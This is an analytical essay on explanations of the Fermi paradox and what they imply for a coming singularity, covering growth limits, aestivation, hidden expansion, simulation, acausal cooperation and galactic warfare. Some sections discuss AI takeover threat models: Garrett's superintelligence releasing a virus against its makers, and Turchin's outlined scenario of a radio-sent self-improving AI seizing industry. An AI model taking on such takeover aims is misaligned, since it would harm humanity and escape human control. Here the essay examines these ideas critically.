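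Exponential growth does have to end, because territory can't grow faster than the cube of time. A civilisation that had spread at the speed of light for 300 years could add only about 1 percent a year to its territory, and after 3,000 years only 0.1 percent. But a civilisation could fill the Galaxy without exponential growth. The New Horizons spacecraft flew past Pluto at about 14 kilometres a second, or nearly 0.005 percent of light speed. A frontier moving at that speed would cross the Galaxy's 100,000 light years in a little over 2 billion years. The Galaxy's disc is around 10 billion years old, so an old civilisation that grew slowly but never stopped could have reached us by now.

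Collapse doesn't easily explain the silence either. Settlements around different stars could hardly trade with each other, so a shortage in one wouldn't necessarily ruin the rest. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) also argues that the sustainability solution fails if growth limits stop only some civilisations before they start to settle other stars.

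Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, propose a more specific mechanism. They start from earlier research on cities, which found that wealth, patents and crime rise faster than population, and gave this equation for a city's growth:

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)·N^β − (R/E)·N

N is the population, Y₀·N^β is the flow of resources through the city, R is the amount of resources needed to maintain one person, and E is the amount needed to add one. Once the city is large, the N^β term dominates, and the equation becomes the power law from the models of an intelligence explosion, with an exponent β of about 1.2. Growth is therefore singular. A real city would run out of resources first and collapse, unless an innovation put it on a new growth curve.

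Each new curve starts with a larger population, N, and the time until the next crisis shrinks in proportion to 1/N^(β−1). With β at 1.2, a city 32 times as large has half as long. Wong and Bartlett suggest that a planet linked by the internet behaves like one very large city. Its civilisation would eventually stop expanding because the next innovation came too late and it burned out, or it might foresee this and choose to stop, much as countries banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

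How soon this happens depends on whether the intervals between crises add up to a finite total, which is Ord's Zeno condition again. Wong and Bartlett say the total is infinite when β is between 1 and 2, so a civilisation that never missed an innovation could last forever. The total is finite when β is above 2, which they think is possible once AI systems mostly interact with each other. But for β between 1 and 2, the total is infinite only if the population at the start of each cycle grows slowly enough, for example by a fixed amount. If it doubled every cycle, the total would be less than eight times the first interval even if β were 1.2.

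Wong and Bartlett acknowledge that they have no evidence yet for their hypothesis. It requires that a connected planet follows the same equation as a city, and that alien societies do too. Earth's population already fits the hypothesis poorly, because its growth is slowing without a collapse or a collective decision to stop. Settlements light years apart couldn't behave like one city because messages between them would take years, so settlements founded before the crisis might escape it. A published reply, *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, argues that Wong and Bartlett underestimate the chance that civilisations keep growing, with occasional periods of reorganisation, until they use the energy of a star or a galaxy.

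In *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, Corbet (2025) proposes a deliberately mundane explanation, that technology everywhere levels off not far above ours, with no further leap comparable to electricity. He thinks a singularity may never happen, or may change the virtual world far more than the physical one. He mentions several signs of a slowdown: Moore's law is faltering, scientific papers and patents have become less disruptive, and Americans use less energy per person than in 1979. None of this shows where a ceiling might be, and energy use per person can fall simply because machines become more efficient.

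A limit set by physics would at least apply to every civilisation, whatever its culture, but Corbet's limit still allows self-copying probes that spread at a thousandth of the speed of light. In his account, civilisations stop exploring out of boredom and fear. After meeting perhaps 100 others, all at about the same level, they no longer think another meeting is worth the risk that their own probes will turn dangerous. If the Galaxy has 100,000 civilisations, his rough middle value, each would explore about 0.1 percent of it, which takes roughly two million years.

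By the same figures, if 100,000 civilisations each explored 0.1 percent of the Galaxy, about 100 of them would have explored the region around an average star, so we should expect old probes in the Solar System. Corbet accepts that finding a single one would disprove his proposal. He suggests that civilisations may pick up each other's stray radio signals first and therefore never send probes. He calls the assumption about probes possibly the weakest link in his argument.

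### What the silence says about a singularity

If growth ends early everywhere, it will presumably end early on Earth too, so the silence is weak evidence against a coming singularity.

If you give even odds on whether other civilisations exist in range and, separately, on whether something stops every civilisation from expanding, you have four equally likely cases. Seeing no sign of expansion rules out only the case where others exist and nothing stops them. Two of the remaining three cases include an obstacle, so the chance of an obstacle rises from 50 to 67 percent. If unstopped civilisations would have an even chance of escaping our notice, it rises only to 57 percent.

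An obstacle to a singularity would not necessarily prevent expansion, because civilisations could fill the Galaxy with slow ships and steady growth. The absence of visible expansion is therefore about as much evidence against slow expanders as against fast ones. A singularity might bring the first launch forward by a few thousand years, which would hardly change what we should see after billions of years.

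Rapid growth could even cause the silence. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, points out that we can detect a civilisation only while it uses technology that our instruments can pick up. If its technological level K grows exponentially at a rate α, it stays detectable for a time

τ = (1/α) · ln(K_max/K_min),

where K_min is the level at which we could first detect it and K_max the level at which it moves on to something we can't detect. Garrett guesses that K_max is a million times K_min. That is about 20 doublings, so the window lasts 20 times as long as one doubling.

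| Time for technology to double | How long a civilisation stays detectable |
|---|---|
| 100 years | about 2,000 years |
| 25 years | about 500 years |
| 5 years | about 100 years |
| 1 year | about 20 years |

On this model, a galaxy full of civilisations that had all gone through a singularity could be as quiet as one where none ever had. In about 50 years, humans have already replaced much of their powerful, steady radio broadcasting with weaker, more varied signals.

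Garrett's argument works well for radio but badly for waste heat, which any civilisation using most of a star's energy must give off, however advanced it is. Garrett recommends looking for such lasting, large-scale effects. Searches for engineered galaxies are therefore better evidence than radio silence, but they measure how much energy civilisations use and can't show how quickly any of them became intelligent.

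### AI as the Great Filter

A year earlier, in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the same astronomer had attributed the silence to AI (Garrett 2024). Garrett argues that every technical civilisation develops AI long before it can live on several planets, because AI is mostly a problem of computation and can advance quickly, while space travel has to contend with energy, materials and a hostile environment. The civilisation would therefore still be on one planet when AI endangered it. Rival groups might give AI systems control of their weapons and start a nuclear war by accident, or a superintelligence might decide that its makers use too much energy and space, and release a virus to kill them.

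Garrett estimates that civilisations therefore last only 100 to 200 years after they begin to send radio signals. With optimistic values for the rest of the Drake equation, the number of such civilisations in the Galaxy at any time is 0.01 × L, where L is that lifetime in years. That gives one or two, which is consistent with radio searches having found none. Garrett bases the lifetime on a comparison of the progress of AI and space travel on Earth, and has no model of how often AI destroys a civilisation.

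On the same numbers, the filter would have to stop almost every civilisation. If 0.01 civilisations arise each year, 50 million have arisen in the last 5 billion years. If AI destroyed 99 percent of them, half a million would be left to settle the Galaxy. Sandberg and colleagues likewise say in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that self-destruction by 99 percent of civilisations would do little to resolve the puzzle. AI would have to spare fewer than one in 50 million to leave less than one survivor on average.

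A more basic problem is that an AI capable of destroying its makers may also be able to build spacecraft, and it doesn't need air, food or company on the way. Garrett accepts that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to spreading through the Galaxy. A takeover by misaligned AI would then replace one possible expander with another, and we would still have to explain why we see neither.

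Some disasters avoid this objection because they destroy the AI too. A nuclear war could wipe out both the AI and its makers before the machines could maintain themselves, or an AI might kill the people who run its power stations before it had learned to run them. An AI might also survive but have a goal that it can fully achieve on one planet, although more resources help with most goals. All of these are possible, but to explain the silence, one of them would have to happen almost every time. AI may well be very dangerous, but the silence is little evidence that it is.

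### Turning inward or waiting

Advanced civilisations might survive and lose interest in territory. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, John Smart's transcension hypothesis holds that they move inward, towards ever denser and more efficient computation. Such a civilisation could do far more thinking than ours in very little space.

The paper replies that even such a civilisation would want backups. It has a single point of failure as long as it stays in one place, and a backup costs very little. A 10-kilogram probe that travels at 1 percent of light speed carries about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, or roughly what humanity now uses in two seconds (not counting the fuel to slow down). The paper writes the condition for sending backups as

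pV > c,

where p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would destroy everything at home, V is the value of survival and c is the cost of the programme. Since c is tiny, nearly any civilisation that cares about its long-term survival should send some. However, the inequality leaves out the chance that a backup one day becomes a rival. A civilisation that worried more about this than about disasters at home could reasonably send nothing.

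Perhaps they are waiting for better conditions. To aestivate is to sleep through the heat, as some animals do in summer. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose that old civilisations are aestivating until the universe cools down. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T requires at least

k·T·ln 2

joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. Some erasure is unavoidable because every computer has to correct errors. The background radiation that fills space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach its final temperature, around 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. The same energy will then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. By this reckoning, the Earth's mass turned into energy in that era would power more computation than the whole observable universe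 could today.

These civilisations first expand to secure raw materials and then shut down, so they could already own much of the reachable universe. The hypothesis also requires that they can agree among themselves to wait and can hold their territory against rivals, and that we wouldn't notice them while they are dormant.

Sleeping civilizations might still be noticeable, because a careful one would try to prevent waste. It could let the stars shine, since a star loses less than 0.1 percent of its mass that way. But about 2.5 percent of the matter that forms stars ends up locked in black holes. To prevent this, the civilization would have to stop the heaviest stars from forming, which should leave galaxies short of bright blue stars. Moving in matter from outside its home supercluster would also be very conspicuous.

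Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that there is no reason to wait in the first place. The gain of 10³⁰ assumes that a computer has to send its entropy, the disorder left over from erasing bits, into the background radiation. It could instead send it to anything under its control that hasn't yet reached equilibrium, such as a hot rock next to a cold one. If such a system now has entropy S and could hold at most S_max, the number of bits it can absorb is

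(S_max − S) / (k·ln 2).

The temperature of the background doesn't appear in this formula, so a civilisation gains nothing by waiting. The universe is full of systems it could use in this way. Waiting becomes useful only when a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference of this kind. Until then, the cooling of the universe is one more reason to expand. Even cold, inert matter would be useful, because a civilisation could build containers from it to trap background radiation, and then send entropy into them.

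Bennett and colleagues built their own model because the original paper didn't give one in enough detail, though Sandberg confirmed that they had summarised the argument fairly. They warn that a more realistic treatment of expanding space could change the conclusions about the far future, but their central point about the present universe doesn't depend on that. This point implies that civilisations that want to compute as much as possible have no reason to sleep now and a strong reason to take more territory.

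### Hiding or spreading unseen

The dark forest hypothesis takes its name from a 2008 novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin, in which the universe is like a forest full of hidden hunters. In the story, no civilisation can be sure of another's intentions across light years, and it isn't safe to wait and find out. A weak neighbour might go through a technological explosion, or singularity, and overtake it before the next message arrives. So the safest course is to stay silent and destroy anyone who reveals their position.

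Earth's survival is some evidence against the hypothesis. Its air has contained oxygen, a likely sign of life, for over two billion years, so any hunter with a good telescope has had plenty of time to find and destroy the planet. Perhaps hunters ignore microbes and react only to technology, but then they risk arriving too late. They would also have to keep weapons or watchers within reach of every planet that might develop technology. A civilisation that did this across a galaxy would already have expanded, and its neighbours would have little hope of expanding later.

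*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, a preprint by the independent researcher Sergey Ivliev, describes a gentler expansion that would also go unseen. He thinks the decisive threshold is an industry in space that AI systems can run, repair and extend without supplies from the home planet. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from it. After that, a civilisation could send one small probe a year to the 10,000 or so stars within 100 light years. If each successful probe built two or three others, there would be a million to a billion outposts within a few million years. They would carry archives, instruments and perhaps genetic material, and would use too little energy for us to see them from afar.

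Ivliev doesn't conclude that such probes are all around us. He thinks it likelier that no old civilisation within range ever reached the threshold, because otherwise we should expect at least a few artefacts nearby. He recommends several ways to check:

- Search the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits in the Solar System for small, inactive objects.
- Look at nearby rocky planets for faint oddities, such as artificial light on the night side or an atmosphere that seems engineered.
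- Listen for short, directed radio signals that don't repeat.
- Continue the surveys for waste heat, which test whether any expansion is conspicuous.

The search for objects would be the most informative because it could produce evidence against his view. A thorough survey that found nothing would make it much less likely that quiet probes are common. A failure to detect faint signals would be harder to interpret, because the probes may be even quieter.

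### One exception is enough

Many of these proposals face Hanson's objection that a few determined colonists, from any civilisation or any group within one, would be enough to break the silence. How serious this is depends on how many civilisations there are. If each decides independently, these are the chances that none of them expands:

| Share that stay at home | 10 civilisations in range | 100 | 1,000 |
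|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An ordinary preference for staying at home could therefore explain the silence if there are only ten other civilisations, but not if there are thousands. Corbet's 100,000 civilisations would have to be more than 99.999 percent reliable in staying at home. Weak explanations can also combine, since fewer civilisations arise if life is rare, and a smaller share of them expand if they are cautious.

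The table holds only if civilisations don't all have the same reason to stay at home. If there is a 5 percent chance that some unknown obstacle stops every one of them, the chance of silence can't fall below 5 percent, however many there are. The objection is therefore weakest against proposals based on physics. It wouldn't apply to a technological ceiling low enough to prevent interstellar probes, but Corbet's ceiling isn't that low. Wong and Bartlett also claim a universal law, though it would have to take effect before anyone left the home planet. The objection is stronger against boredom, a taste for slow growth and a preference for inward computation, because these are all choices and some civilisation could choose differently.

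Another answer to the objection is that someone enforces the silence. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković admit that a single unusual civilisation would break their explanation, but reply that an old civilisation could prevent others from disturbing its region. The hunters in the dark forest would likewise keep any exceptions from lasting. Whoever enforces the silence must already have spread far enough to do so, and Earth's descendants would eventually run into them.

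Ivliev uses the objection against the view that advanced civilisations stay at home, since a single one that wanted backups could fill a large region with probes. But the objection also applies to quiet expansion. If thousands of civilisations had sent out discreet probes, one of them, or one group of probes that had drifted from its instructions, should have begun to build on a scale we could see. Quiet expansion can be the whole explanation only if few civilisations ever start.

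The objection's point about groups within a civilisation depends partly on how superintelligence arrives. If a thousand groups can each launch probes, any one of them could be the exception. After an intelligence explosion that put one group or machine in charge, a single decision might bind everyone. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest that civilisations may need this degree of coordination to survive their own technology, in which case most old ones would have it. That would make a quiet galaxy easier to explain, but the rulers of every such civilisation would still have to decide independently not to expand.

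## Agents that could shape our future without reaching us

Other civilisations could affect what Earth's descendants do without sending ships here. They could send instructions that people here carry out, or be running a simulation we live in. Even agents too far away for any contact might matter, because a superintelligence built on Earth could have reasons to take their wishes into account.

### A program sent by radio

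Most people who work on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) see no danger in listening for signals. Alexey Turchin disagrees. In *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* (2018), he describes how a message could get its recipients to build an AI for its senders:

1. The senders make a beacon that astronomers can't mistake for a natural object, such as a star surrounded by a Dyson swarm.
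2. A weaker transmitter nearby sends a long string of ones and zeros, over and over.
3. The string begins with pictures, encoded line by line as in early television. Pictures of radio parts beside simple symbols teach the recipients to read circuit diagrams.
4. The diagrams describe a basic computer, and the rest of the string is a program for it. Scientists could run the program on an ordinary computer that imitates the alien one.
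5. The message includes bait, such as cures for diseases, a warning about a common enemy or an offer of power over rivals.
6. Somebody runs the program. If the signal's position is public, thousands of people can record it, and each government may fear that another will run it first.
7. The program is an AI that improves itself, takes control of industry and turns the solar system into another transmitter.

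The signal travels at the speed of light, so it would arrive well before most ships. Over 100 million light years, ignoring the expansion of space, it would arrive 100 million years before ships travelling at half the speed of light. It would also have twice the range of those ships, so it could reach eight times the volume. In the outer seven-eighths of that volume, the senders could take control only through whoever picked up the message. Relays could strengthen the signal but not extend its range.

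The advantage almost disappears if ships can travel at 99 percent of light speed. They would arrive only about a million years after the signal and could reach 97 percent of the volume it could reach. Turchin accepts that the attack would be useless if aliens can travel between galaxies at nearly the speed of light.

A signal also has to reach a civilisation it can deceive. Turchin thinks a civilisation is vulnerable only between building radio telescopes and building its own powerful AI, a period that may last just a few decades. The senders would have to keep transmitting until vulnerable civilisations appeared. There would also have to be many of these civilisations, and most would have to die out before they expanded, or ships from a nearer one would probably have arrived first.

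Turchin still expects most signals to be dangerous. A civilisation taken over by such an AI would use most of its energy to pass the message on, whereas Earth uses about one part in 100 million of its resources for messages to aliens. He estimates that one civilisation taken over this way would send as many signals as ten million others. But transmitters that powerful should also be easier to find, and Turchin concedes that we don't see the variety of signals that this competition should produce.

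Decoding an alien message might be harder than Turchin assumes. *How not to download a sinister alien A.I* (2010), on the blog World of Weird Things, argues that aliens wouldn't know our standards for storing and exchanging data, so even a simple greeting might take years to decipher. Turchin replies that the simplest possible computers are much alike, and that engineers anywhere would recognise one. So we could plausibly run an alien program, but it is less clear that the program could outwit people its makers knew nothing about, unless somebody also gave it plenty of information about Earth.

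The program would have to be small, too. At Turchin's suggested rate of 100 bits a second, a gigabyte takes about two and a half years to send. Large language models can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and sending 500 gigabytes would take almost 1,300 years. A faster transmitter would help, and a program designed to learn after it arrives might need far less space, but nobody knows how small such a program could be.

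Turchin considers the necessary combination of conditions not very probable. He still recommends keeping the source of any message secret and running nothing it contains, because the result could be extinction. He allows one exception. If we had only a 1 percent chance of survival, a program with even odds of saving or killing us would improve our chances 50-fold. But we would have to learn those odds from somewhere other than the message.

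### Simulators

In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Bostrom argued that at least one of these statements is true:

- Almost no civilisations at our stage survive long enough to run detailed simulations of people like their ancestors.
- Almost none of those that could run many such simulations choose to do so.
- Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Let F be the share of civilisations at our stage that go on to run such simulations, and N the average number each of them runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the share of people who live in simulations is

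F·N / (F·N + 1).

If one civilisation in a million runs simulations, and each of those runs a billion, 99.9 percent of people live in a simulation. If each runs only a thousand, about 0.1 percent do. The third statement is false only if F, the fraction of civilisations that run simulations, is tiny or N, the number each of them runs, is small.

Only the third statement implies that someone else controls our future. The simulators could alter our world, stop it or decide whether superintelligence ever appears in it. They might have simulated the distant galaxies only as a backdrop. Bostrom also suggested in 2003 that simulating a civilisation far more advanced than ours might take too many resources, in which case the simulators might end the simulation just as we were about to become one. A singularity would then be dangerous for a reason unrelated to anything on Earth. In *Global Catastrophic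 Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, Turchin ranks a simulation run by aliens among the biggest risks from aliens.

The simulation argument assumes that a computer can produce experiences like ours, which some philosophers deny. It also treats us as a random sample of everyone with such experiences, which relies on disputed assumptions about self-sampling and reference classes. Our estimates of what computers can do come from the physics we observe, which might differ from the physics of the simulators' world.

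The chance that we live in a simulation can depend on which interpretation of quantum physics is right. Bostrom (2024) gives an example in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* in which a quantum coin flip decides whether a simulator ever arises. If it does, it runs vast numbers of simulations. If only one result of the flip occurs, and we don't accept the self-indication assumption, the chance that we live in a simulation is about 50 percent. On the many-worlds interpretation, both results occur in different branches, so simulated people vastly outnumber the rest and the chance is close to 100 percent.

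It is hard to know what to do about any of this. Bostrom notes, for example, that delaying superintelligence might reduce the resources the simulation needs if it runs until a fixed date, but increase them if it runs until superintelligence arrives. We can't tell which is the case.

### Cooperation without contact

Whether agents who never interact can cooperate depends on what counts as a reason to act. *Causal decision theory* and *evidential decision theory* both evaluate an act by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability given the act, and adding up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the causal theory requires these probabilities to depend on the act causally, not merely as evidence. The causal theory therefore considers only what the act would bring about, while the evidential theory considers everything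 we should expect to be true if we perform it, including things the act doesn't cause.

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) illustrates this with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who reason alike choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates gives each of the 19 others $2, while one who defects gets $5. Each player receives $38 if everyone cooperates, but only $5 if everyone defects.

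Whatever the others do, a player earns $5 more by defecting, so causal decision theory recommends it. But your own choice is evidence about what people who think like you will choose. If your cooperation raises the probability that each of the others cooperates by p, your expected gain from them is

19 × $2 × p = $38p.

Evidential decision theory therefore recommends cooperating if p is above 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. The agents' choices can be correlated without either influencing the other, just as two pupils who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating.

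Oesterheld applies the idea to a universe large enough to contain many civilisations that can never contact each other. An agent who wants only to reduce suffering might live where little of it remains. She can either prevent one more unit of suffering or produce 100 units of something others value, such as art. Far away, an art lover whose world is already full of art could prevent 100 units of suffering while giving up little art. If the first agent's helping makes it more than 1 percentage point likelier that the art lover helps too, she can expect to reduce more suffering by producing the art.

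With enough agents, even weak correlations matter. If your cooperation made each of a billion others 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, you should expect ten million more cooperators. The agents you help needn't be the ones who can help you, because others in a similar position may reason the same way about you.

Under causal decision theory, the argument for cooperating fails for agents we cannot affect. Someone who follows the theory might still commit to cooperating before being copied, since her commitment would cause the copies to cooperate. But it would not affect distant agents who exist independently of her. The argument holds under most alternatives, including functional decision theory, in which agents should choose as if they were determining the result of the reasoning they share with others.

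Philosophers disagree about the underlying question, which they usually discuss through *Newcomb's problem*. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to also take a second box containing $1,000. Causal decision theorists take both, since the money is already there or not. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always find the million. In the 2020 survey in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 31 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards taking one box. Oesterheld reports that in an earlier survey, specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. The choice of theory also affects how much weight to give universes crowded with alien settlers.

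A common objection to evidential reasoning involves an imaginary gene that causes both throat abscesses and a taste for chewing gum. Gum protects people with and without the gene, but chewers die more often because more of them have the gene. A naive evidential reasoner would give up gum because chewing it would be evidence that she has the gene. But quitting wouldn't change her genes, and she would lose the protection. Oesterheld replies that the gene is a common cause, whereas the players in Hofstadter's game are connected by the reasoning itself. Someone who decides after studying the statistics may also learn little about her genes from her choice.

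That seems a good answer, but it doesn't show that we reason enough like aliens for our choices to be evidence about theirs. There is no agreed way to measure such correlations. We would also need some idea of what distant agents value, and they would have to care about what happens here. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of this research says the subject isn't currently a priority for the organisation.

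If a superintelligence from Earth accepted the argument, it might use part of the reachable universe to serve the values of agents it would never meet. Oesterheld thinks that all cooperating agents should ideally pursue the same weighted sum of everyone's values. Distant agents would then influence what happens here without controlling it, and Earth's values would gain influence elsewhere in return.

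### Norms that may already exist

Bostrom's 2024 manuscript, which he calls a draft, goes further. It argues that powerful agents elsewhere may already have norms that a new superintelligence should respect. He calls these agents the *cosmic host*, meaning whoever's preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They could be galaxy-sized civilisations, superintelligences, simulators or gods. The argument runs roughly as follows:

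1. A host probably exists. A single simulator would be enough, and an infinite universe would almost certainly contain advanced civilisations somewhere.
2. Its members may care about what happens in places they don't control.
3. They may share some norms. Those that meet could bargain, while others could predict each other's choices or arrive at similar values independently.
4. We would have reasons to respect these norms. The host might treat things we care about according to how it expects us to behave. We might also owe it some deference, as guests do in someone else's house, and it might understand morality better than we do.
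5. We should therefore build superintelligence that is a good "cosmic citizen", cooperative and modest in its demands.

Bostrom thinks the host may want us to build superintelligence, because it could understand and follow cosmic norms much better than we can. A delay of a century would probably matter little to the host, but a permanent ban might matter a lot. He therefore thinks the host would have more reason to object to a six-month global moratorium, which might gain support and become permanent, than to a leading developer voluntarily pausing for six months to check its safety measures. The developer's pause would end when competitors caught up.

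The host might also prefer an AI that is easy to satisfy. Bostrom thinks people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of 100. If misaligned AI systems tend to be greedier than people, the host has a reason to hope that we solve alignment. But Bostrom also considers the possibility that alignment failures everywhere produce AI with the same goal, and that these systems make up most of the host. The host might then prefer that we fail too. If so, deferring to it could mean handing the reachable universe to an AI that nobody on Earth wanted, and the comparison with a polite guest seems much less persuasive.

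The essay *What can we say about the cosmic host* breaks the argument into five assumptions. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some recognisable sense, and some must be able to coordinate on a large scale. They must also have stable preferences about the wider cosmos, some of those preferences must give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be only about 17 percent.

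The essay also distinguishes norms from domination. A norm persists because several parties expect each other to follow it, whereas a much stronger party can impose its will. If the host imposes its rules this way, we may have prudential reasons to obey them but weaker moral ones. Advanced civilisations might also disagree with each other, or take no interest in what happens elsewhere.

Even if cosmic norms exist, we don't know what they require. Bostrom suggests keeping resources available until our descendants, or a superintelligence, can find out. This is reasonable advice, but anyone unsure about morality could follow it without believing in a cosmic host.

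## Whether whoever settles a galaxy first can keep it

Sandberg's model of races and Finnveden's simulation both assume that the first settlers of a galaxy keep it. The assumption is safe if there is *defence dominance*, which Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* defines as a situation where defending territory is much easier and takes far fewer resources than conquering it. On Earth, defence dominance has been temporary. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until somebody invented a way to beat them. But once a civilisation has invented everything useful, the balance between attack and defence may stop shifting, and the first division of the stars could last indefinitely.

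In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge tried to work out who would win a war between galaxies under known physics. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, presented the analysis in 2026. Millidge imagines two civilisations, one in the Milky Way and one in Andromeda, that each use the energy of a whole galaxy and have nothing left to invent. The galaxies are 2.5 million light years apart. This relatively short distance favours the attacker, but Millidge concludes that a well-prepared defender would almost certainly survive.

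### Three weapons

The warnings in this table are the longest possible, for a defender who sees the launch.

| Weapon | Energy | Travel time | Longest warning | Main counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated lasers | 10³⁵ watts in total | 2.5 million years | None | Move unpredictably |
| Projectiles at 90% of light speed | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules per kg | 2.78 million years | 280,000 years | Push them off course |
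| Projectiles at 99% of light speed | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules per kg | 2.53 million years | 25,000 years | Push them off course |
| Invasion fleet at 50% of light speed | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules per kg, including fuel for braking | 5 million years | 2.5 million years | Attack it while it brakes |

Lasers powered by Dyson swarms across the galaxy would have the power of about 260 million Suns. Breaking the Earth apart takes about 2 × 10³² joules, so the full beam would need around two milliseconds. (Wiblin gives a few microseconds, which is an arithmetic error.) The target would have no warning because no signal can travel faster than the beam.

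However, the attacker has to aim using light that left the target 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. The attacker can predict the positions of stars and planets well enough to hit them, but not the position of anything with an engine. Suppose a habitat changes its velocity by 100 metres a second, less than half the speed of an airliner, just after that light leaves. Ignoring gravity, it could end up anywhere within 1.7 light years of where the attacker expects it. Spread over a circle that size, the whole beam would be about a tenth as bright as sunlight on Earth.

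Projectiles can steer towards a moving target. At 90 percent of light speed, one kilogram carries as much energy as 28 megatonnes of TNT, so it needs no explosive. It takes 2.5/0.9, or 2.78 million years, to arrive. Light from the launch takes 2.5 million years, so the defender has about 280,000 years to prepare. More generally, a projectile that the defender first sees at a distance of d light years leaves a warning of

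d(1/v − 1) years,

where v is its speed as a fraction of light speed. From 100 light years away, that is only 11 years.

The defender can make the projectile miss without destroying it. Lasers can blind its sensors and boil off part of its surface, which pushes it sideways, and a small push is enough if the projectile is still far away. Dust clouds along the likely routes would also help, for the same reason that dust endangers fast probes.

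An invasion fleet has to stop when it arrives. Wiblin says this takes about as much equipment again as speeding up, but for a rocket it is far worse. The mass at the start of braking, divided by the mass that arrives, is

((1 + v)/(1 − v))^(1/(2u)),

where u is the speed of the exhaust as a fraction of light speed. If u is 0.1, a ship travelling at half the speed of light needs 242 tonnes of fuel for every tonne that arrives. At 90 percent of light speed it needs about 2.5 million tonnes. The exhaust also points towards the defenders for thousands of years, and any ships that survive have to fight a galaxy's whole industry with their own supplies millions of years away. Wiblin thinks a fleet would be useful only after the other weapons had badly weakened the defenders.

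### How far distance protects

Wiblin advises the defender to take the hydrogen out of the stars and divide it among billions of habitats on changing orbits, each with enough fuel for billions of years. This wastes some energy, and messages take longer to travel between the scattered habitats, but no single strike can do much damage. The defender also gets information sooner. An attacker in Andromeda cannot see the result of a strike until at least five million years after launching it, while the defender can send news across the Milky Way in about 100,000 years.

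These advantages shrink at shorter range. In the 2023 interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg concludes that war is unlikely on some scales but not on others. Lasers, missiles and debris are a terrible danger in Earth orbit because targets are so close together, whereas somebody on Mars would have months to dodge a missile.

If the attacker in the laser example is only 100 light years from the habitat, its information about the habitat is 200 years old when the beam arrives, and the habitat can have strayed only about four times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The light of 1,000 Suns, spread over a circle of that radius, would be more than 200 times as bright as sunlight at the Earth. So a civilisation might be able to defend its galaxy against attackers from other galaxies but not a star against its neighbours. Two civilisations that reached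 the same galaxy at about the same time could well fight over it.

Wiblin also calls intergalactic war probably irrational, because the attacker would almost certainly spend more than it could gain. But a war could use a great deal of energy and still be worthwhile. Suppose an attacker spends 1 percent of its galaxy's energy on a war that lasts 10 million years, which adds up to 100,000 years of the galaxy's full output. If it wins a similar galaxy and uses it for 10 billion years, it gains 100,000 times what it spent. Even a very small chance of winning would then make the war worthwhile, unless the fighting ruined the prize or provoked damaging retaliation.

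### Errors in the physics

An anonymous online critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, raises nine objections to Millidge's reasoning, although it concludes that defence probably does win. The most serious concerns diffraction, the spreading of light as it leaves a mirror. At distance L, a beam of wavelength λ from a mirror of width D makes a spot with a radius of about

r = 1.22·λL/D.

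Visible light from a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide in Andromeda would make a spot here with a radius of about 14 million kilometres. A spot 300 kilometres across would need an array of mirrors about 100 million kilometres wide, which would still fit around a single star. The critique's figure is 1,000 to 10,000 times larger, which would suit millimetre waves but not visible light.

Diffraction would do little to protect the Earth. If a civilization in Andromeda beamed 10³⁵ watts at us using many separate 1,000-kilometre mirrors, the Earth would catch about one part in five million of the light, enough to break the planet apart in roughly three hours.

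The critique also objects that lasers spread across a galaxy can't be coordinated during a battle, because signals between them take too long. This delay would stop the attacker from improvising, but the attacker could set a timetable far in advance, and separate beams don't have to be in phase to hit the same planet. The critique is right that black holes, which Millidge suggests as shields, would work poorly, since their gravity bends passing light towards whatever is behind them.

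Another objection is that deflecting a projectile takes a lot of energy. The critique estimates 10²⁰ joules to give a billion-kilogram projectile a sideways speed of 25 metres a second. But at 90 percent of light speed the projectile carries about 10²⁶ joules, so on these figures deflecting it takes a millionth of the energy needed to launch it. The critique also describes projectiles revealing themselves by braking, which they have no reason to do, and arriving before their own light, which is impossible.

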